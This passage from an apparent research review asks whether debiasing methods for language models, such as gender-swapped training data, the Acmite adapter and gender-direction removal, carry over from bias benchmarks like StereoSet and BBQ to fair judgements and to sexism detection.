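Most of these trials measure success on a benchmark such as StereoSet or BBQ, but someone choosing a model to assess complaints needs to know whether a better benchmark score would carry over to the model's judgements of those complaints.

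There is some evidence that these safeguards could work beyond short scenarios and multiple-choice tests. Karvonen and Marks found their gender direction using short invented scenarios, and removing it still narrowed the gap on real résumés with realistic prompts. *GenderAlign* improved BBQ scores and human ratings of free-text answers. Lan and colleagues also give a few self-selected examples of Acmite avoiding unsupported assumptions in open-ended writing.

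The evidence against this is stronger. Benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same model. Before any debiasing, Qwen3 had a bias score of only 0.14 on the ambiguous BBQ questions, but it preferred the stereotype in 57.5% of CrowS-Pairs comparisons and 67.5% of StereoSet sentences. A model can also do well on a simple version of a task and badly on a realistic one, as Mistral Small did when the hiring prompt described Meta. In the study by Jung and colleagues, models that scored as less sexist on a questionnaire tended to write more stereotyped reference letters.

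StereoSet's score also records only which word is likelier, not by how much, so a model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the sentences and strongly rejects it in the other half gets a perfect 50%. More importantly, a benchmark that tests whether a model describes girls as "soft" rather than "determined" doesn't measure whether it blames someone more for wronging a woman. The models that Sharma and colleagues tested rated women as more harmed and more reasonable in the same dispute, and correcting the word association may not change those judgements.

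A lower benchmark score is therefore a reason to try a method, but weak evidence that it makes verdicts fairer.

### What a sexism detector could lose

All these methods reduce the effect of gender, or stereotypes about it, on the model's answer. That is the aim in hiring, but a model needs some of this information to judge sexism.

Gender-swapping training data can produce wrong labels. Under a women-only definition of sexism, the label "sexist" is right for "Women belong in the kitchen" but wrong for the swapped copy, "Men belong in the kitchen", which keeps it. Park and colleagues' test also relies on an any-gender definition, because it requires the same answer for "I hate women" and "I hate men". A developer using a women-only definition could swap only the harmless tweets, which should still reduce false alarms like the one about the "good woman".

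Acmite raises a different problem because its adapter is trained to make stereotypes count for less, and the stereotype is the evidence when a model judges whether a remark is sexist. The adapter switches on when the input resembles a stereotype, as many sexist remarks do. Lan and colleagues didn't test whether this harms such judgements. It might not, since the adapter learned from neutral tasks in which the stereotype was irrelevant, and a model can presumably recognise a belief without relying on it.

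Moving a model's activity to the midpoint between women and men might leave it able to detect that a remark is about gender, but less able to identify which gender. That may not matter much if sexism is defined as prejudice against any gender, but it could make correct answers impossible if the definition covers only prejudice against women. Karvonen and Marks say they aim to stop gender from influencing decisions without necessarily erasing the model's concept of it, but they tested only hiring decisions.

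Removing gender completely is difficult in practice, which limits both the harm and the benefit. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) replaced names, pronouns and other gendered words in 8,992 letters for medical residents. Classifiers then guessed the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy, though always guessing "man" would have been right 69% of the time. But words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" tended to indicate a woman, and the paper reports that guesses stayed better than chance even without the most telling words.

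The only direct evidence on the trade-off comes from Park and colleagues' trial, in which nearly closing the error gaps lowered AUC on real tweets from 0.887 to 0.873. This small loss is hard to interpret because the real tweets had the same imbalance as the training data, so treating "woman" as a sign of sexism would have raised a classifier's score on them. Part of the loss may come from no longer using that cue, and part from missing real sexism. To separate the two, researchers would need a balanced set of real remarks about women and men, labelled under a stated definition, and would need to compare miss and false-alarm rates for each gender before and after the change. No published trial appears to have done this with a current LLM.
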